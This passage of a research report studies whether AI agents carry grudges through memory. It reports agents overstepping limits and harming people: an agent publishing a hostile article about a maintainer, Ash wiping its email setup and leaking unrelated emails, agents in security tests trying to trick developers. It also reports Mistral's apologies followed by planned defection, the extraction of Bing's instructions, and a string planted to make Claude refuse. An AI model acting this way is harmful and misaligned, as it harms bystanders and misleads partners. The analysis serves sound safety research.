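The sceptics have no evidence that the operator gave an order, and Shambaugh has no logs that rule one out. His 75% estimate is a reasonable judgement by someone who studied the case closely, but it relies heavily on an interested party's account.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted unprompted, because tools that do either are about equally worrying. This is fair as a warning to the public, but the difference is large for the study of memory. If the operator ordered the attack, the quarrel was the operator's, and the agent's files explain very little.

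### "Don't stand down"

The persona file that the operator published begins by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" It also includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. The passage most relevant to the case, headed "Don't stand down", states that if the agent is right, it is right, and that it should not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it.

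The file is at best a partial explanation for the attack. An agent with these instructions could plausibly take a refusal for bullying, but Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no instruction to hurt anybody and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Its "only real rule" begins by telling the agent not to be an asshole, and the agent broke that rule within half an hour of a refusal. Many people have presumably given their agents similarly brash personalities, yet reports of attacks like this one remain rare.

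It is unclear who wrote the passage. The operator, quoted on Hacker News, could not say which model had introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that some of the drift in its files began there. Shambaugh divides his 75% between two versions of events but does not say how much he gives each. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and neglected the consequences. The misspellings ("Your a scientific programming God!") and the file's rule that the agent must tell its user about any change support this version. In the other, the agent rewrote the file little by little, as OpenClaw's default text encourages it to. This version is supported by the many lines that read like AI prose. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator put in several lines and the agent added and edited others.

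Earlier versions of the file would probably settle the matter. Shambaugh asked for its history, but the operator released only one version. The agent's copy, published in a farewell post, matches that version but lacks the last few lines. The match shows only what the file contained at the end.

If the agent wrote "Don't stand down" after spending time on Moltbook, then earlier sessions affected its conduct towards Shambaugh. But that would be behavioural drift, a general readiness to fight. Neither Shambaugh nor matplotlib appears in the file, and the agent might have treated any maintainer who closed the request that night the same way.

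### What is missing for a carried conflict

Two of the four conditions are easily met here. *Two Hours of War* is a conflict record because it ties a dispute to Shambaugh's name and GitHub handle and includes a plan for dealing with him. The attack was also clearly a change for the worse. An agent trying to avoid another refusal could have read the contribution policy or gone to a different project, and had no need to speculate in public about a volunteer's insecurities.

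The case does not meet the condition about a later session. The agent's "war" began two hours after it submitted its patch. On the simplest reading, the refusal was still in its context window when it wrote the article, so it did not need persistent memory.

The 59 hours of recorded GitHub activity could have come from many sessions. The operator had told the agent to run almost everything through scheduled jobs, and Shapira and colleagues explain that such jobs can run in separate sessions in OpenClaw. One job might have submitted the patch, and another might have found the refusal while checking for mentions. Even then, the second job would have read about the refusal on GitHub, minutes after Shambaugh wrote it, and not in a stored note about an old dispute.

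Nobody has compared the agent with and without its notes. An outsider could not set up that test properly, because the operator rotated between models and has not said which one was running that night.

The agent had written down that it would monitor Shambaugh and document future incidents. Afterwards it went on submitting code to other projects and blogging about it, but Shambaugh reports no further attacks on him or anyone else, so the record had no known effect. This is limited evidence, because the agent had little time to revive the dispute. By 21 February, when Slashdot covered its shutdown, it had been gone from GitHub for at least a short while, which left about ten days at most. The agent also mentioned guidance, given after the incident, not to waste tokens on arguing with maintainers, and this may be why it did not revive the dispute.

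The apology refers to "a Matplotlib maintainer" and never names Shambaugh, whereas both hostile posts name him repeatedly. If the agent had still been running in May and had met him again, a keyword search of its old posts for his handle would have returned the attack and the plan to monitor him but missed the apology. Search by meaning might have found all three. Naming the other party in an apology would make it easier for an agent to find later, which would help the reconciliation last.

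### Six agents in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, the February study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents, ran at almost the same time as the Rathbun case and has the conversation logs that case lacks. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases from the study's two weeks, and the failures they list include agents sharing libellous claims with other agents. The nearest thing to a conflict record in their account of Ash, one of the six agents, came from outside the laboratory.

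The incident began when a researcher named Natalie gave Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret from its owner, Chris. Ash agreed, then let slip that a secret existed. Natalie asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, after Natalie had approved this twice. Ash lost access to its mail, but the message stayed on the provider's server, where Chris could still read it.

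The next day, Chris asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook that presented the episode as proof that it could refuse harmful requests even from authority figures. A day later, acquaintances told the researchers that somebody else's agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list, accusing it of accessing and deleting Natalie's password without authorisation, "which constitutes credential theft".

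The charge was wrong on nearly every point. Natalie had volunteered the password, she had asked for the deletion, and the email was still there. The researchers do not say how the other agent learned of the incident, but the timing suggests that it was through Ash's own public post. If so, the other agent recorded as a crime something Ash had boasted about.

An "arrests" list could help carry a conflict from one session to the next, because it names a party that other agents can recognise, records a grave accusation against it, and contains nothing to suggest that the accusation might lapse. But Shapira and colleagues report no consequence for Ash. Nobody is known to have refused it help, warned others away from it or contacted it about the charge. The agent that kept the list had no quarrel of its own with Ash. As with Rathbun's plan to monitor Shambaugh, no later conduct based on the record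 is known.

A dispute can also make an agent too compliant, as another episode shows. A researcher named Aditya had sent Ash an email that was lost because of a technical fault. He rejected every solution Ash proposed, then unfairly accused it of violating his privacy. Ash apologised. Aditya said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine emails that did not concern him. Rathbun, by contrast, had responded to a polite refusal with an attack. The two agents had different personas and quite possibly different models, so it is hard to say why they reacted differently.

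Doug was warier and refused when Aditya asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner. It sent a follow-up email to justify the refusal, but during the exchange it also disclosed the owner's private email address. Given what Aditya was trying to do, a lasting note about him would have been reasonable self-protection at that point.

In the study, an agent also failed to recognise who it was dealing with. Flux once mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash diagnosed the problem correctly but did not step in. The confusion lasted about six minutes and ended amicably. An agent that makes this kind of mistake could also attribute an insult to the wrong person in its memory.

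These incidents show that an agent may end up on another agent's blacklist over a misunderstanding, but not how often this or the other recorded behavior happens. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and did not try to estimate rates. They invited people to break the agents and did not follow OpenClaw's advice against letting strangers talk to an agent directly.

### Public text as memory

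It is tempting to conclude that a stateless model cannot pursue a dispute. An episode from 2023 shows that this is too quick.

In February of that year, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot did not remember earlier conversations, but it could search the web. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had got it to reveal its confidential instructions and published them on Twitter. In a later conversation, he gave it his name and asked for its honest opinion of him. It searched, found what he had done, called him a potential threat to its integrity and confidentiality, and told him not to try to hack it again.

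In the prompt [*M* ‖ *q*], the search results took the place of *M*. The web was the memory store, the search engine did the retrieval, and von Hagen had written the conflict record himself. The episode is closer to a carried conflict than the Rathbun case, because a record of an earlier dispute demonstrably entered a later conversation and changed the answer. The chatbot would probably not have told a stranger who asked for its opinion to stop hacking. But the episode caused no real harm. The chatbot could not act on its opinion of von Hagen, and it gave one only because he asked.

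That same month, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published a long conversation in which the Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The story received worldwide coverage, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. In August 2024, Roose wrote that chatbots from other companies had become hostile to him. When asked how it felt about him, Meta's Llama 3 produced a tirade that ended with the statement that it hated him. Roose had no earlier conflict with these models. He suspected that they had absorbed the coverage, much of which cast him as the man who got the Bing chatbot shut down.

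If he was right, this is a different route from von Hagen's. Text that a model finds by searching leaves its context when the session ends, and someone can take the page down. But training on text changes the model's parameters, θ, and emptying the memory store does not reverse that change. Roose found that he could influence what chatbots found by searching. He put flattering text about himself on his own website, hidden from human visitors, and some chatbots picked it up. People with something to hide could use the same method, and so could their enemies.

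Shambaugh considered from the start that other AI systems might read the attack. In his first post, he asks what would happen if an employer's HR department had ChatGPT review his application and it came across the attack. Like the agent, he also wrote for machines that had not yet taken part in the dispute. He addressed his long reply in the matplotlib thread mainly to future agents that might read the page, so that they would learn how to behave.

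His worry soon had some support. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, has copies of the agent's posts with short summaries that were apparently written without access to the full text. The summary of the attack repeats the agent's version of events, describing the post as a case study of "gatekeeping behavior" with Shambaugh as the main example. The summary of the apology describes someone coming to terms with matplotlib's programming interface and offers plotting tips. A model that used only these summaries would have a description of Shambaugh as a gatekeeper but no record that the agent had withdrawn the charge.

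On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica made matters worse by running an article about the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot to fetch quotes from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that it had made some up. One of the reporters later said he had mistaken an AI paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words, according to the AI Incident Database's *Open-source maintainers*. Ars Technica retracted the article and its editor-in-chief apologised, but in its notice the site at first said only that the story "did not meet our standards". As Shambaugh complained, some readers took this to mean that the facts of the wider story were wrong, when the problem was the site's coverage.

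About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to its article without reading his account or the full thread. There is no reason to expect an AI model given only that article to judge the dispute better.

When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to look into his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. He attributed this to the sensitivity of the subject. Readers of his blog suggested instead that people had posted a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue all over the agent's pages. If they are right, the string kept Claude from reading both the attack on Shambaugh and his defence.

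### Later in 2026

An incident in which an agent returned to an old dispute after a break would be much stronger evidence than anything above. The AI Incident Database lists three incidents from 2026 under the heading of open-source maintainers. Two are the Rathbun attack and the invented quotations. The third began on 26 July, when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, many of which reportedly involved attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. The institute reportedly detected and contained the activity, and nobody identified any real-world harm from it.

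A maintainer may well find that more alarming than an angry blog post. But the agents were pursuing a task rather than a grudge, and the developers were either in the way or useful. Nothing in the entry suggests that any of the developers had offended an agent before. So a hostile or dishonest approach from an agent doesn't necessarily mean that it remembers an earlier slight.

The absence of a clear case from the database is weak evidence that there are none. People report incidents they notice, and they noticed MJ Rathbun because it published an angry post naming its target and sent him the link. A conflict carried from one session to the next could easily be harder to notice. If a company's support agent kept a note that a customer had been abusive, and then gave that customer slower and less complete answers, the customer would see only mediocre service and have nothing to report.

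## Do agents that remember past wrongs cooperate less, and can they make peace?

In an experiment, unlike in a real incident, researchers can vary how much of the past an agent sees and count how often it cooperates with its partner. Most of these experiments use games, because games assign points to every favour and betrayal. In many of them, language models cooperate less when they can see more of the past. The reasons are less clear, and "holding grudges" is probably not the best description.

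### Why memory can support cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. These are the usual payoffs, in points for the player on the left:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

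Repetition can change this, provided that the players remember. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *δ* of another. One player follows a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: it cooperates until its partner defects, and from then on it always defects. A partner that keeps cooperating can expect a total of

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

A partner that defects gets 5 points once and then 1 point a round:

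5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which gives

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So permanent retaliation deters betrayal if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The threat depends on memory, because a player that forgets earlier rounds cannot treat a partner that betrayed it differently from one that did not.

A milder rule, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it needs to remember only one round. It consistently beat its rivals in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, according to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*. Its threat is weaker, because a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points and loses only 3 in the next round. The threat deters such a defection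 if 3*δ* ≥ 2, so another round must be at least two-thirds likely.

### One mistake, and how much to forgive

When players make mistakes, retaliation lowers their scores. Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Under tit-for-tat, suppose Anna defects by accident while Ben cooperates. In the next round Ben copies her defection, while Anna copies his earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles, so each gets 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

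Another mistake can restore cooperation, but it can just as easily turn alternating defections into constant mutual defection. If mistakes continue at a small rate, in the long run the pair will cooperate in a quarter of rounds, alternate defections in half and both defect in a quarter, for an average of 2.25 points per agent per round.

The remedy is to forgive some of the time. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes a family of strategies by two probabilities, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and the chance of cooperating after the partner defects, which is the strategy's forgiveness. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and generous tit-for-tat is (1, *q*), with *q* above zero.

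A high *q* ends accidental quarrels quickly, but it also invites exploitation. Take a game that is almost certain to continue. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points. It then meets retaliation with probability 1 − *q*, which costs it 3 points. The betrayal does not pay as long as

3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* ≤ 1/3

If generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability *q*, a partner that always defects averages 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* points a round. That is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if *q* ≤ 1/2. The other limit, 1/3, is stricter, so generous tit-for-tat should forgive one defection in three. At that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average and has less than a 2% chance of leading to ten or more.

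A longer memory can help here, because it lets a player judge whether a defection was a slip. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) includes a formula for this. Suppose that each move comes out wrong with probability *ε*, and that the player begins with a belief of *p*ʰ that its partner means well throughout *h* rounds. After *k* defections, good intentions are still the likelier explanation if

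*k* < ½ [*h* + ln(*p*ʰ/(1 − *p*ʰ)) / ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*)]

With *p* = 0.85 and *ε* = 0.1, a player that can see only one round should not excuse a defection, while one that can see ten rounds should excuse up to four. By this reasoning, more memory should make an agent more forgiving.

Simulations have not settled whether memory helps cooperation. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, ran 164 strategies through simulated evolution, and players with long memories did better than many that excel in two-player contests. But Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, report that some researchers find that memory supports cooperation, others that long memory traps players in cycles of punishment, and others that a middling length works best. In all of that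 work, a programmer decided in advance how the players would use what they remembered. A language model reads its history as text, and nobody knows beforehand how it will interpret that history.

In experiments by Ma and colleagues in 2021, as later researchers summarise them, a very long memory reduced cooperation among human players, who got confused by the detail and held grudges.

An early result suggested that language models were harsher still. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired GPT-4, a model from 2023, with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. This could have been self-interest rather than a grudge, because defecting throughout is the self-interested choice when the number of rounds is known, as it was here. When the researchers told GPT-4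 in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected in every round and gained points by doing so. It did start cooperating again when they added one sentence explaining that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

### *The Memory Curse*

Ten rounds are too few to show what a long history does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, published in May, ran games of up to 500 rounds and varied the history length, the number of past rounds that an agent can see. They used nine lengths from 0 to 80, seven language models and four games, with three runs of each combination:

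- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. By the arithmetic above, permanent retaliation deters at *δ* = 0.5, and the highest safe rate of forgiveness is one in two.
- In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to put a point into a shared pot. The pot grows by half and all three split it equally, including anyone who gave nothing.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both get the lower claim, but 2 points move from the player who claimed more to the one who claimed less. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
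- In the trust game, mutual cooperation earns 10 points each and mutual defection 4 each, while betraying a trusting partner can earn 20.

All the players in a game were copies of the same model. Each round, the model received the rules, the visible history and an instruction to maximise its long-run total. The prompt also gave a 99% chance of another round, far above the minimum at which retaliation can sustain cooperation. The model reasoned in writing before it chose.

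Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by the researchers' classification. In the other ten it stayed above 90% once the agents could see at least two rounds. These are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
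| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

Agents usually cooperated less when they had no memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates across the seven models ranged from 2.7% to 81.7% without any history, but all seven reached 99% or more when they could see just one previous round. This fits the theory, since an agent cannot reward or punish a partner whose moves it cannot see.

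Cooperation sometimes fell with histories much shorter than 80 rounds. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 84.9% to 36.2% when the visible history grew from three rounds to five. If results from games carry over to notes, an agent that keeps notes on only a handful of incidents involving someone could already be less cooperative with them.

The count of 18 covers very different cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation declined only for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B, and Mistral-7B still cooperated 85.3% of the time with 80 rounds in view. In the trust game, Mistral-7B counts as a decline although it lost only 3 points between lengths 2 and 80. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma and hardly at all in the trust game, so a model's resistance to a bad history can depend on the game. Some figures also varied widely between runs, such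 as Llama-4-Scout's 45.8% in the public goods game, which has a standard deviation of 24 points.

The likely mechanism begins with a chance defection, which can happen because the models choose partly at random. The partner then retaliates. If only two rounds are visible, these moves soon drop out of the prompt, but if 80 are visible, they stay for 80 rounds, and each further retaliation adds to the record. Under the formula for excusing mistakes, a long history makes an isolated slip look like an exception. But if the slip sets off a run of retaliation before either side forgives, a long history makes the partner look hostile, and the original accident is only one of dozens of recorded moves.

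### Fewer cooperative words

In some experiments, Liu and colleagues call the agents with 80 rounds of history "grudge-holders", but their analysis of what the models wrote gives a different impression.

The researchers counted two kinds of words in the models' reasoning: defensive or hostile ones such as "betray", "punish" and "risk", and cooperative ones such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive". In the five models for which they give figures, the frequency of hostile words changed by no more than about a tenth between length 2 and length 80. Cooperative words became rarer in all five, by 7% to 57%. The largest fall was in GPT-OSS-20B, from about 36 to 15 per thousand words, and its hostile words also became slightly rarer.

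Such counts are crude because "defect" is on the hostile list, though a model may use it just to restate the rules. But the sample passages that the researchers print show the same pattern. With two rounds visible in the trust game, Gemma-3-12B chose to cooperate after a defection, to break the pattern and see whether its partner would respond. With 80 visible, it stayed with the steady 4 points of mutual defection and wrote, "No change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior." GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 rounds visible in the public goods game, would contribute only if both other players did so first. If all three copies follow that rule, none of them ever contributes. By round 500, with 80 rounds visible, the model's reasoning just repeated the previous round's result.

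The agents seem to have stopped considering that the future could differ from the past. They don't seem to be taking revenge, so a filter for angry language in an agent's notes or reasoning would miss the problem.

### Changing the partner, the past and the reasoning

To find out which side was responsible, the researchers paired agents that could see two past rounds with agents that could see 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less than its partner in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout cooperated 32.3% of the time with the short history and 4.2% with the long one. The short-history agents also cooperated less in these pairs than they did with each other. When both agents were short-history copies of Llama-4-Scout, they cooperated 45.2% of the time.

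Results were less consistent for groups of three in the public goods game. A lone GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history cooperated 37.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for its two long-history partners. But with Llama-4-Scout, mixed groups cooperated more than groups of only short-history agents, and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in every mixture. The paper's claim that a single long-memory agent spreads distrust through a group therefore holds only for some models.

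A more revealing experiment kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. If the sheer length of the text were confusing the models, this should not have helped. It helped a great deal. The table compares it with the main experiment's results for agents that could see only the last two rounds, all in the trust game and in per cent:

| Model | 80 real rounds | Last 2 real rounds only | 78 invented peaceful rounds, then the last 2 real ones |
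|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |

All five models cooperated more when given an invented good history than when they saw only the last two rounds. So removing a bad record recovers only part of the possible cooperation, and records of a partner's good behavior add to it. But when the history combined 40 invented rounds with 40 real ones, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout lost this benefit, and their cooperation returned to around 11%.

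The content of the invented history also mattered in a variant of the traveler's dilemma. With two real rounds in view, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the invented history was entirely peaceful, but only 3.1% of the time when that history mixed extreme cooperation with extreme defection.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which means they trained the existing model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 1,751 passages of reasoning about the future, taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in three games that were not in the training material, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding hardly changed.

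The researchers take this as evidence that thinking ahead protects against a bad history, but the model may simply have learned to cooperate, since 98% of the passages that passed their filter for forward-looking style ended in cooperation. They acknowledge that their method reduces this possibility but doesn't rule it out. They report no games between the retrained model and a partner that kept defecting. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that cooperates nearly 100% of the time with copies of itself forgives sensibly or lets anyone exploit it.

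The last intervention was to have the models choose without writing out their reasoning. The researchers conclude that deliberation makes the problem worse, because the models use it to list past defections. With 80 rounds visible, dropping the reasoning raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in 4 and left it the same in 7. The most extreme example was Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, which cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned and 100% when it did not.

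More cooperation without reasoning does not necessarily mean more forgiveness. Answering without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and in no round of the public goods game when 80 rounds were visible. In the public goods game, it cooperated 79.2% of the time with exactly three rounds visible and never at any other length. Such an agent is hardly reacting to its partner. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% without reasoning, so reasoning cannot be the only cause of the decline.

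These experiments come closer than any public incident to the comparison that defines a carried conflict, because the researchers changed only the record the agents could see, and that record concerned a known partner. But the record covered one continuous game rather than an earlier session, and the agents saw every move in a fixed format, without writing notes or retrieving anything. It is also hard to say that the agents behaved worse than self-protection required, since it isn't vindictive to stop contributing after 80 rounds of mostly one-sided sacrifice.

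### Newer models

The seven models in *The Memory Curse* are all open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and none was among the strongest available. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on frontier models, the most capable of their time. The closest evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models knew that these games lasted ten rounds, and they could always see the whole history.

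Affonso measured how often each model cooperated immediately after its opponent had cooperated, and immediately after its opponent had defected. The rates are in per cent and cover all the cooperation games:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | Grudge-holder |
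| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | Anti-reciprocator |

Among the models that usually return cooperation, even the most forgiving forgave far less often than one time in three, the rate that works best for generous tit-for-tat. This may be partly because some of their opponents were programmed to always defect, so forgiving them would have been pointless.

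The label "grudge-holder" is again too strong. Tit-for-tat also never cooperates immediately after a defection, but it bears no grudge, because it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. Telling the two apart requires observing how a model responds once a partner that defected earlier has gone back to cooperating. Akata and colleagues did this with GPT-4, but Affonso gives no such figure for the Gemini models. The labels also don't match the forgiveness rates closely, since GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the frontier models played each opponent only once in each game.

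Llama 3.3 70B's willingness to cooperate depended heavily on the set-up. It almost always cooperated in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma at every history length above zero, but in Affonso's cooperation games it returned an opponent's cooperation only 14.3% of the time. Affonso's models knew which round would be the last, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) offers one small demonstration of quick reconciliation. Two players repeatedly choose a number, and low numbers are the cooperative choice. In round 6 the experimenters made the opponent jump to 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5.0. In round 7 they cut the opponent's number to 2.5, and the agent stopped retaliating and came down to 3.75. However, this was a single staged betrayal, and the quarrel lasted only one round.

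Hishiki and colleagues tested a situation closer to ordinary social life, where agents can walk away. They put 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, on a two-dimensional map. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. Each had a personality defined by five numerical scores. It also kept a separate history of its last few encounters with each other agent, even after the two lost touch. That makes its memory much closer to a conflict record than a running log of one game would be.

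The agents cooperated 90% of the time with no history, 26% with one past encounter per opponent, 14% with two and 8% with three. They also drifted apart, and their average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5. As the histories grew longer, the agents described the past more negatively in their comments on their decisions.

This can be reconciled with the finding of Liu and colleagues that agents with no history rarely cooperate, because even the "no history" agents on the map could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting. Both experiments are compatible with the idea that a little information about a partner helps and that more can hurt. The program also added noise to the map by flipping 3% of choices at random. When Hishiki and colleagues left out the personalities, memory did much less damage and cooperation broadly held up, which suggests that whether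 a long record does harm can depend on the persona.

### Apologies, payments and what follows

Players in most of these games cannot explain a defection or apologise for one. In *From Apology to Action* (November 2026), Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues let players do both. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had just ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list. Each then saw what the other had written and chose its next move. The scenario ended there, so the study covers the first step towards peace but not whether peace lasts.

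Points were penalties, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each side received 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one side defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers ran 8,640 such scenarios, using GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Claude apologised less selectively, and in the version with the harshest penalties it sometimes apologised after both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised nearly every time its partner had betrayed it. In all 30 scenarios where the models had no earlier history, both sides apologised and then defected.

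In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its victim's penalty points. The table shows what happened after one agent betrayed the other. The first two columns of figures come from the first experiment, in which agents could offer only words, and the last two come from the second.

| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Victim then cooperated | Apologiser offered payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
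|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Whether agents cooperate after apologising therefore depends mostly on the model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for a betrayal, although Gemini's victims forgave it less than half the time. Claude was more likely to cooperate after a betrayal if it had apologised (73% of the time) than if it had not (41%). After mutual defection, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologised (about 49% of the time) than if it did not (94%).

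Mutual cooperation followed all eight of Gemini's paid apologies. In the 22 cases where Gemini only apologised, it kept its word every time, but the victim defected in 18 of them. A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck, but the agents chose when to pay, so something else about those cases may have persuaded the victims to cooperate. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with mutual cooperation following 9 of its 16 unpaid apologies and only 3 of its 14 paid ones. MJ Rathbun's apology came without payment and left the attack on Shambaugh online.

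Some broken promises look more like confusion than deceit. The prompts called defection "Option A", and Claude at times proposed that both sides "cooperate" by choosing Option A, then chose it. Once, it also paid two points in compensation when making the proposal. After being betrayed, Mistral always expressed regret, offered a payment of zero and encouraged both sides to choose Option A. It then defected in all 30 cases, 21 times against a partner that cooperated. Someone who read only the messages would have taken them for sincere attempts at repair.

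The models differed as widely in how readily they forgave as in how readily they apologised. In the experiment with payments, Mistral agents that had just been betrayed defected on their next move in 59 of 60 cases, compared with 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. A company that switched its agent from one of these models to another could change how the agent treats everyone recorded in its memory files, even if the files stayed the same.

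Part of the study also gave the models a memory of one earlier round, including its result and who had apologised for it. Earlier apologies had little effect on whether Gemini apologised, but a large effect on Claude. After betraying its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both sides had apologised in the earlier round, and 23% of the time if only Claude had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%. If notes have the same effect, an entry recording that the agent apologised to Ines Duarte and got no apology in return would make a second apology less likely.

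## Does memory change how an agent judges and treats people later?

In the games, an agent's record of its partner affected its next move in the same game. Outside games, an agent may read an old note while doing a different task. For example, it might have a note about a refused patch in its context when it assesses a bug report from the same maintainer. Experiments from 2026 show that notes can bias such later judgements, even when nothing hostile happened in the session that produced them. None of these experiments shows an agent turning against someone it had quarrelled with.

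### False criticism after a request for rigour

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that agents write after harmless conversations. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In each experiment, the agent first dealt with a scripted user and could save a note. Then, in a fresh session, the software loaded the resulting memory and gave the agent a new task whose right response did not depend on that memory. The researchers also ran the new task without any memory, which is the comparison that the definition of a carried conflict requires.

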